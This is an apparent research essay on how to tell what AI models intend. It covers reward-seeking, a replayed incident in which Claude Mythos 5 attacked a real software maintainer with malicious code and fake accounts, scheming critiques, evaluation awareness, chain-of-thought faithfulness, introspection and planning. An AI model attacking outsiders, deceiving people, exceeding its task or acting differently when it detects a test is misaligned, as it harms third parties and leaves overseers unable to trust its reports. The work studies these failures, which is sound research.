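By Davidson's standard, this is good evidence that a belief about the grader helped cause the late version's choice. It doesn't settle whether the model wants high grades for their own sake or to protect some other aim, such as avoiding modification, since both would produce the same shift. The results also don't show a lasting plan. They are evidence about the trained network, though, because the beliefs were in its weights and affected many tasks. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property that a model has on a particular range of inputs, since the same model may think about graders in coding tasks but not in ordinary chat.

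### Replaying an attack on a real developer

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, gave Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity exercise in which it had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The testers deliberately left internet access on and turned the usual cyber safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to an outside software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

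The model had called the people it was targeting "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. If it believed this, the attack may have resulted from a mistake about what was real. According to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), the institute was not yet sure in August how far the model had believed it.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident. During a long job, the harness periodically replaces the full record with a summary of the work so far. The researchers took one of these summaries from just before the malicious submission and replaced misleading words like "persona" with neutral ones. They added as many as 16 clarifications suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the exercise and that the model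 was on the real internet. They left the task and the half-finished attack unchanged. A simulator without internet access supplied the results of the model's actions.

With about four clarifications, the model usually said, when asked, that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. But when it carried on with the job instead of answering questions, it continued the attack in all 25 runs, even with 16 clarifications. When the summary also had a section with an instruction not to attack, the model continued the attack in only 3 of 25 runs.

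An innocent mistake about the maintainer therefore can't be the whole explanation, since correcting it should have stopped the attack. This doesn't prove that the model was thinking about the truth while it attacked. Someone can know that a guest is allergic to nuts and still not think of it while cooking. Depending on the model, between 11% and 57% of the runs in which the attack continued contained any explicit reasoning about real-world harm.

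Järviniemi and colleagues think the model engaged in a form of motivated reasoning. They identified 15 kinds of invalid argument in models' answers about whether the maintainer was real. Most commonly, models cited a file in the project that gives instructions to an AI coding assistant, although plenty of human developers keep such files. In other cases, models assumed that the attack was the intended solution and concluded that its victim must be part of the exercise. All the invalid arguments supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. If the errors were merely careless, we would expect some to support the opposite conclusion.

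Another possibility is that the model was only carrying out the next step in its notes. If so, it would continue when the notes contained new facts and stop when they contained a prohibition, which is roughly what happened. A second experiment makes this unlikely to be the full explanation. It used 100 simulated scenarios in which the notes described failed attempts at the exercise, and the model had to find an outside target for itself. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did so in 32%, four other models did so in between 0.3% and 8%, and two never did. When Mythos 5 did not try, it mostly cited practical obstacles rather than harm or the limits of the task.

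The evidence best supports the reading that the model was trying to complete the exercise and treated attacks on outsiders as a way to do so. Anthropic reached a similar view of other incidents involving its models, in which it found "biased reasoning" and "recklessness". Nothing in the replays suggests that the model wanted to hurt the maintainer for its own sake. Researchers could test this reading by giving the model the protected data through a legitimate route. If it then dropped the attack, that would show the attack had been a means of completing the exercise.

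It is much easier to establish that the model intended to mislead the maintainer than that the coding agent intended to mislead its developer. Fake accounts that press for a change are useful only if the maintainer believes they belong to other people. The model could have intended to mislead the maintainer even if it thought the maintainer was a character in the exercise.

Models other than Mythos 5 also showed a gap between their answers and their actions. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often continued the attack in situations where they said it would harm a real person. When the question was just whether the maintainer was real, however, the gap was clear in only three models.

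### The comparison with talking apes

Summerfield and colleagues, who also work at the UK AI Security Institute, think researchers have been too quick to find hidden aims in language models. They compare studies of AI "scheming", the covert, strategic pursuit of misaligned goals, to attempts to teach apes sign language in the 1960s and 1970s. Researchers were delighted when a chimpanzee, Washoe, saw a swan and signed "water bird". Later, the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every session with his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the signs.

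Summerfield and colleagues argue that studies of scheming rely too heavily on anecdotes. In one widely repeated story, GPT-4 hired a worker through TaskRabbit and lied to him to get past a CAPTCHA, but they say a researcher suggested the website and did the browsing.

Many studies also lack control conditions or a clear account of what would count as scheming. One study of models that cheat at chess counted some unexpected moves as attempts to hack the game because the model might have been trying to confuse its opponent, but it might equally have been playing badly. In other studies, researchers told a model to achieve its goal at all costs and left it only an unethical way to do so, which makes it hard to distinguish scheming from following instructions.

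The last complaint is about loaded words such as "pretends". A model that pretends must keep its own beliefs while acting on different ones, and Summerfield and colleagues doubt that this makes sense for a system that can play any number of characters. They want researchers to speak of deception only after showing that the model represented the truth while stating something false.

Summerfield and colleagues also reply to objections they expect. One is that a single case is enough to reveal a danger. They answer that one wrong line call doesn't show whether a tennis player cheats or made a mistake. Another is that the stakes justify accepting weaker evidence, and they reply that the importance of a conclusion shouldn't affect how we assess it. They concede that AI is advancing quickly and that running every possible control could delay urgent findings.

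Another objection is that scheming can be part of following instructions. One reply is that it would then be less worrying and shouldn't be called scheming. That may be right about the word, but an agent can follow an instruction and still intend what it does. If a manager tells a salesman to meet his target at all costs and the salesman forges an order, he intends to forge it, even though his aim of meeting the target came from the instruction.

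The critique applies less to the 2026 studies. Højmark and colleagues compared matched copies of a model and included parties other than the grader as controls. Järviniemi and colleagues counted outcomes over hundreds of replays, and the original incident involved real people rather than fictional characters. But their conclusion about motivated reasoning still depends heavily on what the model wrote, which they acknowledge is difficult to verify.

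### When the model notices the test or changes its role

A counterfactual test can mislead in either direction if the model recognises it as a test. A model that thinks its surroundings are simulated may do things it would avoid if it thought the victims were real. One that thinks researchers are checking its conduct may behave better than usual.

Both problems affected the 100 scenarios. GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of runs that the results of its actions were fabricated, so its attacks are weak evidence of what it would do to real people. The possibility of an alignment test came up in only 2% of Mythos 5's runs. It came up far more often in runs of newer Anthropic models, which attacked rarely or never. Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell whether those models have better aims or are better at spotting tests. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push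 Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the institute disagree about which explanation is right.

Measuring how often models notice a test doesn't show how much noticing it affects their behaviour. cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, but gave little or no estimate of how that awareness changed what the model did.

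Training beliefs into a model reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. In one transcript that Højmark and colleagues reproduce, a model sides with users because it expects graders to reward that choice. It would appear to care about users, although it was seeking the graders' approval.

A changed prompt can also affect more than the belief it was meant to change. When Ward and colleagues asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making an explosive, it translated them. When the user added that they already knew how to make the explosive, and named it, GPT-4 refused. Applied mechanically, the behavioural test implies that GPT-4 had translated the text to teach the user, because it refused once the user claimed to have that knowledge already. More plausibly, naming the explosive made the model recognise what the text was about or give more weight to avoiding harm.

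The same thing could happen with the coding agent. Telling it that the developer will check every changed test by hand makes deception pointless, but also suggests a strict workplace. The model might start playing a more careful engineer and stop editing tests, even if it had never aimed to mislead anyone. As a control, the prompt could instead say that the developer checks the spelling of every comment by hand, which is equally strict but has no bearing on the deception. If that sentence also stops the edits, the model is probably playing a different character. If only the warning about the tests stops them, the edits probably depended on the developer not finding out.

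## What a model's own words show about its intentions

The coding agent also leaves a written record. Before the edit, its chain of thought might contain the sentence "I'll put the program's dates into the tests so that they pass." If the developer later asks for an explanation, the agent might reply that the expected dates looked wrong. And if the developer asks "Did you mean to change the tests?", it might answer yes or no. These texts bear on the agent's intention in different ways:

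- A plan written before the edit is part of the intention if the agent's later steps depend on it. It is a mere report if something else had already settled the edit and would have produced it whatever the agent wrote.
- An explanation written after the edit comes too late to have guided it. At best it is an accurate report, and for that to be more than luck, it has to depend on whatever produced the edit. It can become part of a new intention if the agent goes on to act on it, for example by defending the wrong dates in its next job.
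- An answer to "Did you mean to do that?" is also a report. The model might consult some trace of what it was going to do, or it might reread the log and judge whether the edit looks like its own work, which any other reader of the log could do as well.

### When written reasoning does the work of a plan

Researchers test whether a model's answer depends on its chain of thought by tampering with the reasoning. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) lists the usual methods: ask for the answer without any reasoning, insert an error into the reasoning, reword it without changing its meaning, or replace it with filler. If the model gives the same answer after reading filler, it didn't need the reasoning. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that Lanham and colleagues used several of these methods on Claude models.

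Sometimes only part of a chain of thought serves as a plan. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) describes an experiment that damaged individual steps and measured the effect on the answer. Damage stopped affecting the answer about 70–85% of the way through the reasoning. By then the model had apparently settled on its answer, and the remaining steps only looked as if they led to it.

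A researcher could change the plan in the coding agent's chain of thought, as with a task list passed from one copy of the model to the next. If the agent edits the tests anyway, the original plan may not have affected what the agent did, or the model may not have treated the changed text as its own.

In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) studied this problem with harmless preferences. They took a model that reliably preferred, for example, indie games to blockbusters, and inserted reasoning in favor of blockbusters. Claude Opus 4.5 returned to its usual choice 48.6% of the time. In about half of those cases, it still identified the inserted reasoning as its own when asked. A stable preference can therefore override a written plan even when the model reports nothing odd about the plan.

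### What the reasoning leaves out

Another kind of experiment adds a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is B. If the model switches to B, the hint influenced it, and researchers check whether the chain of thought mentions the hint. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) reported an early measurement. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* summarises the result as reasoning models disclosing their use of hints in only 1–20% of cases.

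Newer results vary widely. The same paper reports that Young (2026) tested 12 open-weight models and found that faithfulness rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and that training method predicted a model's rate better than size did. It also cites a finding that rewarding only correct answers during training lowered faithfulness by 10–14 points without lowering accuracy. This matters for coding agents because much of their training rewards passing tests. These percentages are hard to compare across studies because researchers use different hints and different rules for what counts as mentioning one.

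Models often mention a hint in their reasoning and then leave it out of the answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a hint had influenced one of 12 open models. In 55.4% of them the model acknowledged the hint only in its reasoning, and in 11.8% it acknowledged the hint in neither the reasoning nor the answer. A developer who reads only the coding agent's final report could therefore miss an admission in the log.

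A hint can also shape a model's reasoning. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, was asked to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, which it can't do without a calculator. When the user mentioned having got 4, the model wrote that the cosine was 0.8. Its activations showed that it had got 0.8 by dividing the user's answer by 5, although its written steps started with the cosine and used it to reach the answer.

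A model may leave an influence out of its reasoning and still state its aim correctly. A shopper may choose a jam partly because it is at eye level, but say only that she wanted something for breakfast. Her explanation is true, although it leaves out a cause. On Davidson's account, the reason she acted on must be a cause of her choice, but it needn't be the only one.

*Position* (2026) describes a measure better suited to claims about intention. Researchers change the factors that are decisive according to the chain of thought, then check whether the model's behaviour changes as its reasoning implies. Suppose the coding agent writes that it is changing the dates because the specification gives 1 March. A researcher can change the specification to 29 February and run the agent again. If the agent makes the same edit, the specification was not its reason.

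### Decisions that come before the reasoning

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, asked whether models decide before they reason. They gave two small open models two sets of requests, along with a list of tools, such as a function that sets a speaker's volume, and recorded whether each model called a tool. They then used a probe to predict that decision from the model's activations just before the first word of reasoning. The probe scored above 0.9 for both models on both sets of requests, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

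They also steered the models by adding or subtracting the average difference between activations that preceded a tool call and those that didn't. This reversed between 7% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model and the set of requests. Steering with an unrelated direction reversed none. In one example, a user asked for the song "Baby Shark" and the only tool was the volume control. Without steering, the model explained that it couldn't play music. With steering, it reasoned its way to setting the volume to 100. The models often rationalised reversed decisions like this in their chain of thought instead of resisting them.

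This is good evidence that written reasoning can be a justification for a choice that has another source. It is weaker evidence that the models had decided before they began reasoning. A probe may predict a tool call because the activations reflect that a suitable tool is available, which can make the call predictable before the model has decided. The steering also continued while the models were reasoning, so it didn't only change a decision they had made beforehand.

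A probe that seems to have found a model's decision may only have found the next word. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, studied models solving puzzles with several possible answers. The models often named wrong candidates while working towards the right one. Just before a model named a wrong candidate, one probe identified that candidate 96.6% of the time. A similar probe, trained to find the model's final answer at the same point, succeeded only 22.1% of the time, against 18.6% for guessing. One token before the model wrote its final answer, a probe could identify that answer 85.7% of the time.

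That can't explain how a probe predicts a tool call before the model has done any reasoning, because the call is still many words away. The pattern also isn't universal. With a different model, task and probe, Han and colleagues could read the final answer more easily than the next candidate.

Some decisions do form late. *Why2Speak* (2026) used a probe to predict whether a model would act or abstain. For the first three-quarters of the reasoning, the probe scored between 0.64 and 0.68 on the same scale from guessing to perfect, about as well as a prediction from the text alone. At the end it scored 0.976.

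### Why hard tasks are different

When a task needs more work than one pass through the network allows, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back, so some of the reasoning that produces the answer must appear in the text. On the puzzles that Han and colleagues used, Llama-3.1-8B was right 17.8% of the time when it answered directly, which is no better than guessing, and 51.1% of the time when it wrote out its reasoning first. Qwen3.5-4B solved nearly all the puzzles with written reasoning, and a probe found no trace of its answer before it wrote the reasoning. Han and colleagues point out that a probe's failure doesn't prove that the reasoning was necessary, but Llama's improvement is hard to explain if its written reasoning didn't contribute to its answers.

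By contrast, a model can follow a simple hint, such as an answer the user suggests, in one pass without working anything out. The low rates at which models mention hints in experiments are therefore weak evidence of how openly they reason through difficult problems. METR argued in 2025 that chains of thought may be highly informative despite being "unfaithful".

Replacing three dates is easy, and a coding agent could do it without writing down why. A chain of thought that doesn't mention deceiving the developer is therefore only weak evidence that the agent had no such aim. Disguising changes across twenty files while keeping the commit notes consistent would be much harder without written reasoning, so the absence of such reasoning from the log is stronger evidence that the agent didn't plan to do this.

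### Explanations given afterwards

Researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One part of the calculation estimates that the sum is near 92. Another part computes the last digit, which is 5 because the two numbers end in 6 and 9. Together they produce 95. But when asked how it got the answer, the model instead described the method taught in schools, writing that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1, and then added the tens.

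The model learned to add because adding correctly helped it predict text, and it learned to explain addition from people's explanations. Nothing in that training required its explanation to match its method, so it probably wasn't hiding anything. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) cites the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson, who showed in 1977 that people, too, often make up explanations of their own behaviour.

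The example is only limited evidence against claims about intention, because the model correctly reported that it had added the numbers, even though it misdescribed how. Similarly, a tennis player can know that she is trying to hit the ball down the line without being able to describe how her brain controls her arm. When Anscombe asks "Why?", she is asking for the person's reason for acting, not a description of the mechanism.

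However, the reasons an agent gives can be wrong in the same way. If the developer asks the coding agent why it changed the tests, it will probably give the reason programmers usually give, that the expected values were out of date. The agent could write this whether or not that was why it changed them. The developer could treat the explanation as evidence only after finding that it fits something the agent did earlier, such as looking up the correct dates.

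### "Did you mean to say that?"

Anthropic's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* tested whether a model's account of its intentions depends on anything inside it. In one experiment, researchers showed Claude Opus 4.1 a sentence and asked what word came to mind. They then wrote the model's reply for it, using an unrelated word such as "bread". When they asked whether it had said "bread" on purpose or by accident, the model usually said it was an accident.

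The researchers then repeated the conversation, but added a pattern for "bread" to the model's activations while it was processing the original sentence, before the word appeared in its reply. They had obtained this pattern by recording the model's activations when someone asked about bread and subtracting the average for other words. The model now tended to accept the word as intentional, and it made up a reason why bread had come to mind.

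The visible text was the same in both versions, so the model's answer must have depended partly on its activations before the reply. The researchers tested 50 pairs of sentences and words and compared the result with the effect of adding the pattern for some other word. Adding the "bread" pattern later, while the model was reading the question about its intention, didn't have a similar effect. The number of denials fell significantly only when the researchers intervened within a certain range of layers, and the effect was largest slightly past the middle of the network. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 showed the largest drop, and many other Claude models showed smaller ones.

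The result is evidence that the model has self-knowledge, and that this self-knowledge easily fails. The model's answer was wrong, though sincere as far as anyone can tell. Its answer drew on something like its earlier intention, but the researchers had planted that intention, and the intention hadn't produced the word.

Asvin G. and Lindsey found a similar effect in Llama-3.1-70B in *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026). They asked the model to think of a food and explain why it was interesting, and then to report whether someone else had written the beginning of its answer. After the model had answered in its own words, they replaced its stored activations for the request with those from a request about haggis. The model could then wrongly report that someone else had started its answer. For all eight topics they tried, including sports and philosophers, the replacement produced this error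 at some point in the conversation.

Replacing the activations also worked in reverse. When the researchers had supplied an opening about haggis, the model attributed it to outside interference, but replacing the activations made it treat the opening as its own. Across five topics, the probability it gave to outside interference started between 0.56 and 0.99. The replacement lowered it to below 0.01 for four topics and to 0.16 for the fifth. This worked even after the model had finished its answer, which suggests that the model makes the comparison only when it has to report on it.

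The Llama result has a simpler interpretation. The replaced activations contain the user's request as well as any intention the model formed on reading it, so the model may just have detected that an essay about pizza is an odd reply to a request about haggis. The Anthropic experiment is less open to this objection because it added a single concept and left the request in place.

### How reliable these answers are

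In a different experiment from the Anthropic study, the researchers told the model that they might inject a "thought" into its activations, and asked whether it noticed one. They counted a success only if the model named the right concept and reported the injection before mentioning the concept in any other way. With the best settings, Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time, which is the study's best-known figure. None of Anthropic's released models gave a false alarm in 100 trials without an injection. But when the researchers asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", without explaining the experiment, Opus 4.1 seemed to recognise its own state in just 2 of 50 answers.

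Later studies dispute what such successes mean:

- *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source* (2025) found that injections made Llama 3.1 8B more likely to answer "yes" to any question, which fully explained its apparent success. The Anthropic researchers had checked Opus 4.1 for this by asking unrelated questions, and found no such increase.
- Lederman and Mahowald (2026) found that large open models can notice an injection without knowing what it contains. They then tend to guess a common, concrete word such as "apple".
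- Singh and colleagues added a condition in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with some topic, and nobody touched its activations. Open models often reported an injected thought here as well. They may be detecting that something is odd, without detecting that the oddity is in their own activations.

A model's denial is also hard to interpret. *Latent Introspection* describes a Qwen model whose answers denied any injection, although its activations clearly showed one. Giving the model accurate information about how AI introspection works raised its detection rate from 0.3% to 39.9%, with only a 0.6% increase in false alarms. According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Rivera and Africa trained models to detect steering with up to 95.5% accuracy. Untrained models may therefore have more information about their own states than they report.

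When agents are asked whether they did a longer job, their answers depend on much more than whether they did it. Wang and colleagues showed models records of coding work and asked whether they had written them. Some, including GPT-5.2, were more likely to claim successful work than failed work, but Claude Opus 4.6 denied writing most of its own successful records. In another test, Claude Opus 4.5 denied writing 88% of records that contained serious misconduct by someone else. The test included no records of the model's own misconduct, so it may deny misconduct whoever committed it. If the coding agent tells an angry developer "I didn't mean to change the tests", the job's failure may explain that answer better than any memory of what the agent intended.

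### Knowledge without observation

The "bread" experiment doesn't show practical knowledge in Anscombe's sense, because such knowledge doesn't come from observation. The model didn't rely only on its own transcript, but it still checked, by comparing the word with an earlier state. Practical knowledge also has to come from whatever produces the action, and the planted pattern had no part in producing "bread".

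A better experiment would let the model choose its own word. Researchers could look for the internal state that led to the choice, remove it, and then ask the model whether it meant to say the word. If the model said it hadn't, its answer would have depended on the same state that led it to choose the word.

Singh and colleagues, by contrast, hold that introspection in the strong sense requires a model to represent its own internal states as such, and they argue that no current experiment shows this. The Anthropic researchers don't claim to have shown it directly either. Anscombe doesn't require it for someone to know what she is doing. A driver who says "I'm turning left" is talking about the turn, and she can know she is making it without inspecting her mind.

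By Anscombe's standard, a coding agent could know what it was doing without being able to introspect. Suppose it writes "I'm changing the expected dates so that the tests pass", makes that edit, and corrects the edit when one of the dates fails to save. If changing the sentence would have changed the edit, the sentence guided the action as well as describing it. The sentence would then be better evidence of what the agent intended than anything it wrote when the developer asked about the edit an hour later.

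## How to show that a model plans ahead internally

If the coding agent planned its edit without writing the plan down, the plan existed only in its activations. Researchers have looked for such plans in models writing rhyming poems, where it is easy to say what the model would be planning for.

Suppose a model is given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and has to write a second line that rhymes. It writes "His hunger was like a starving rabbit", one word at a time. It could have improvised, choosing each word to follow from the ones before it and looking for a rhyme only at the end. Or it could have chosen "rabbit" first and then picked the other words to lead up to it. Both methods can produce the same line, so the text doesn't show which one the model used. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that the company's researchers expected Claude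 to improvise and set out to show that it didn't plan ahead.

### Why reading a later word from the activations is not enough

A later word can be predictable without any planning, so a probe trained on the activations at the end of the first line could predict "rabbit" even if the model had not planned it. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict the 12 well in advance, although the model only has to add two to the last number.

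A probe may also find information that the model doesn't use, such as information left over from earlier processing, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) found that networks can encode grammatical properties of a sentence even when their task doesn't require them.

Hanna and Ameisen tested whether models plan ahead when writing stories. They gave models the first sentence of a story and asked for a second sentence that introduced a new animal. For Llama-3-8B, a probe on the last token of the prompt predicted which of four common animals would appear, scoring between 0.6 and 0.7 on a scale where 1 is perfect. They then replaced all the activations at that token with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. If the model had stored its choice there, the other animal should have appeared. In every model they tested, the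 other animal appeared less than 10% of the time. The model could still read the rest of the prompt, so perhaps it used clues there to choose the animal only when it had to write the word, and the probe had picked up on the same clues.

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, found a similar gap with couplets. In the largest models they tested from three families, a probe could predict the rhyme from the activations at the line break, before the second line began. They then patched in activations from a couplet with a different rhyme. This switched up to 63% of second lines to the other rhyme in Gemma-3-27B, but had almost no effect in Llama-3.1-70B, where the rhyme still depended on the last word of the first line. Ma and Rui suggest that the activations at the line break may encode the sound of that word simply because the model attends to it there, even if no later step uses that information.

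### Information that happens to help later

A model may use earlier information later without training having taught it to prepare that information in advance. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, distinguish two explanations for this later use. In "pre-caching", the model computes something because it will be useful later, even if it doesn't help with the next word. In "breadcrumbs", the model computes whatever helps with the next word, and this happens to help with later words too.

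The difference comes from how training adjusts the weights. Let ℓⱼ be the model's error in predicting the word after position j, and let θᵢ be the weights as used at position i. The weights are the same at every position, but it helps to separate their effects. Training follows the sum

Σᵢ Σ_{j≥i} ∂ℓⱼ/∂θᵢ

The terms where j equals i improve the model's current prediction, while those where j is greater than i improve later predictions and so encourage pre-caching. Wu and colleagues trained "myopic" models without the latter terms and measured how much worse those models did.

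They first invented a task that rewards preparation. At each position, the model receives a random number x and a signal z, which is either 0 or 1. It has to output

yₙ = zₙ × [sin(10xₙ₋₁) + … + sin(10xₙ₋₁₀)] + (1 − zₙ) × xₙ

When z is 0, the model repeats the current number. When z is 1, it needs the sines of the last ten numbers, which are hard for a small network to compute all at once. It is easier to compute each sine when its number arrives and store it.

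The normally trained model learned to do this. When z was 1 in 30% of cases, its error was 0.003, while the myopic model's was 1.03, not much better than the 1.26 from always answering zero. The normal model stored the sines even when z was 1 only 1% of the time, even though a stored value then had about a 90% chance (0.99¹⁰) of never being needed. The probes are more convincing than most because a linear probe can't compute these sines from the original numbers, so if they can be read from the activations, the network must have computed them.

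Wu and colleagues got a different result on ordinary text, using small models with the GPT-2 architecture. Prediction error was 3.28 for the normal model, 3.40 for the myopic one, and 5.33 for a model that could see only the current token. The myopic model therefore got most of the benefit of earlier words without being trained to prepare for later ones, although pre-caching mattered more in larger models.

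Planning is compatible with either explanation. People who write couplets often choose the rhyme before they finish the line, so guessing the rhyme helps to predict the words that lead up to it. A model could learn to think of "rabbit" early just because this improves its next few predictions. On the other hand, a model that stores sines is preparing for later without aiming at any particular output. Wu and colleagues' distinction is about why training produced the information, but to find out whether a model is planning, researchers have to establish what the information does.

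### Forward and backward planning

Hanna and Ameisen define planning by two things that an internal representation of a later word or concept must cause:

- In forward planning, the representation causes the model to produce that word or concept more than one token later.
- In backward planning, it also causes the model to produce earlier words that lead up to it or make it fit.

They require both conditions, and use the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin" to show that a model can meet the first without the second. A model may already represent "Austin" when it reads "Texas". If removing that representation stops the model from writing "Austin" two words later, the model meets the first condition. But it would probably have written "is" without the representation, since "is" follows naturally whatever the capital is called. The model therefore probably doesn't meet the second condition,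 which requires the representation to affect the words leading up to "Austin".

In "She is an accountant", by contrast, "an" is right only because of the next word. A model that chooses "an" because it already represents "accountant" is planning backward, though only by one word.

The second condition is closer to what people usually mean by a plan, because it concerns steps chosen for what they lead to. The animal stories would probably fail it even if they met the first. One model wrote about "a small, curious fox", but many other animals could be small and curious, so the model need not have chosen those words to lead to "fox".

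### The "grab it" couplet

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) tested both conditions on Claude 3.5 Haiku. They first built a replacement model, which imitates part of the network using 30 million features that are easier to interpret than the network's own components. This let them trace a word Claude had written back to the features that contributed to it.

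If Claude had improvised, the researchers expected the trace back from "rabbit" to show two sets of features meeting at the end of the line, one favouring words that rhymed and the other words that made sense. Instead, important parts of the trace led back to the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line. There, features for the sound of "it" had activated features for two possible endings, "rabbit" and "habit". The "rabbit" features then contributed to Claude writing "rabbit".

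This trace was only a hypothesis about Claude, because it came from the replacement model. The researchers tested it by changing Claude's own activations at the line break and letting it write the whole line again, 500 times for each change. When they suppressed "rabbit", Claude tended to end the line with "habit". When they injected a feature for "green", taken from another poem, it wrote lines that ended in "green". The second result is especially informative because the injected feature changed the ending even though "green" doesn't rhyme with "grab it". These experiments support the hypothesis that Claude plans the ending before it writes the line.

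In backward planning, a planned ending affects the words that lead up to it. Lindsey and colleagues found this in the line "His hunger was like a starving rabbit", where they traced the word "like" back to the "rabbit" features at the line break. Those features had activated others that are typically active before comparisons such as "like a". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, Claude replaced "like" with wording that could lead to "habit".

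The researchers also tried the same change at each position in the text, suppressing "rabbit" and "habit" and injecting "green". The change affected the final word only when made at the line break. The "rabbit" and "habit" features were active only at the line break, so there was nothing to suppress elsewhere. But injecting "green" could in principle have worked anywhere, including just before the last word, where a model that improvised would choose its rhyme.

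A result from one couplet could be a coincidence, so the researchers injected "rabbit" and "green" into a random sample of 25 poems. Claude ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. It prepared for the new ending better in some of these lines than in others. After a first line about moonlight, Claude led up to "green" by mentioning a meadow, but in a poem about a bot named Claude it wrote "who tried to be helpful and green". When "rabbit" was injected into a poem about rain, Claude ended the line with "a timid hare", which suggests that the feature represents the animal as well as the word.

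The 70% figure measures how often Claude wrote towards a word the researchers had chosen for it, not how often it plans when nobody interferes. The researchers found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined. In the others, Claude may not have been planning, or the replacement model may have had no feature for the word Claude was planning. Anthropic researchers later repeated the couplet experiment on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, using a different method. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) reports that changing the planned word worked about half the time.

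### What the replacement model leaves out

The replacement model imitates the parts of the network that process each position separately, but not attention, which moves information between positions. Instead, the researchers copy Claude's attention pattern for each text and hold it fixed. The trace can therefore show that information moved from "grab it" to the line break, but not why.

A trace sometimes leaves out the most important part of a computation. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended. The trace showed that Claude correctly answered "B" because a feature had marked option B as correct. It didn't show how Claude knew that 1945 was the right year, because that part of the computation depended on attention.

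The imitation is also imperfect. For a smaller test model with 18 layers, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original only 50% of the time on texts that left out the easiest predictions. To study a particular text, the researchers add corrections wherever the replacement differs from the original. These make its output match exactly, but nobody can interpret them. When someone used scrambled spelling to ask Claude to write malware, the trace at the scrambled words consisted almost entirely of corrections, so the researchers couldn't find out what had led Claude to refuse.

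The traces normally show only active features, so they can miss the cause when a model does something because a feature was switched off. For example, Claude has features for being unable to answer, and it answers questions about famous people partly because other features suppress those "unable to answer" features.

A replacement can also produce the right output through different steps from those the original model uses. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* studied this type of replacement in a toy model whose workings were already known. The replacement could turn a process with several steps into a sum of single steps with the same result. A trace from such a replacement could miss a stage of planning or misrepresent how the stages were connected.

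These limits affect the details more than the main finding about the couplet. The researchers changed Claude itself, and the last word of a line is easy to check. With an incorrect trace, they probably would not have found where to intervene to turn "rabbit" into "habit". The account of what happened between the line break and the last word is less certain. The couplet is also a case where the method worked, and Lindsey and colleagues estimate that it gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the texts they try.

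### The checks in order

Someone who wants to show that a model planned a later word can go through these checks:

1. Try to predict the word from activations recorded before the model writes the words leading up to it, and make the same attempt with ordinary text. This guards against mistaking general predictability for preparation. Ma and Rui's probes could not predict ordinary text eight tokens ahead any better than word frequencies could, but they did much better on rhymes about that far away.
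2. Change those activations, let the model continue, and see whether the later word changes. This rules out information that is present but unused, as the animal probably was in the stories.
3. Make a random change of the same size, to rule out the possibility that any disturbance would have the same effect. Then patch in activations identical to the ones already there. If the output changes, the code is faulty. Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, found a real error this way.
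4. Look at where an injected word appears. It may come out immediately instead of serving as a destination. When Jacopin injected a word at the line break in a small open model, it became the first word of the new line in 703 of 720 cases, and the rhyme at the end didn't move to match it.
5. Repeat the change at other positions. A change just before the rhyme can work on a model that is improvising, and Jacopin found that even random features had their greatest effect there. An effect at the line break is much harder to explain without planning.
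6. Check whether the words in between prepare for the new ending. Hanna and Ameisen removed the last word from a model's original line and from the line it wrote while they steered it towards a new rhyme. They then steered the model towards the new rhyme again and had it finish both lines. If the steered line had prepared for the rhyme, the model should have found it more easily there. It did about equally well with both, so forward planning was not enough to establish backward planning.
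7. Repeat the experiment on cases chosen at random and report the failures, so that one striking example doesn't stand in for the model's usual behaviour.

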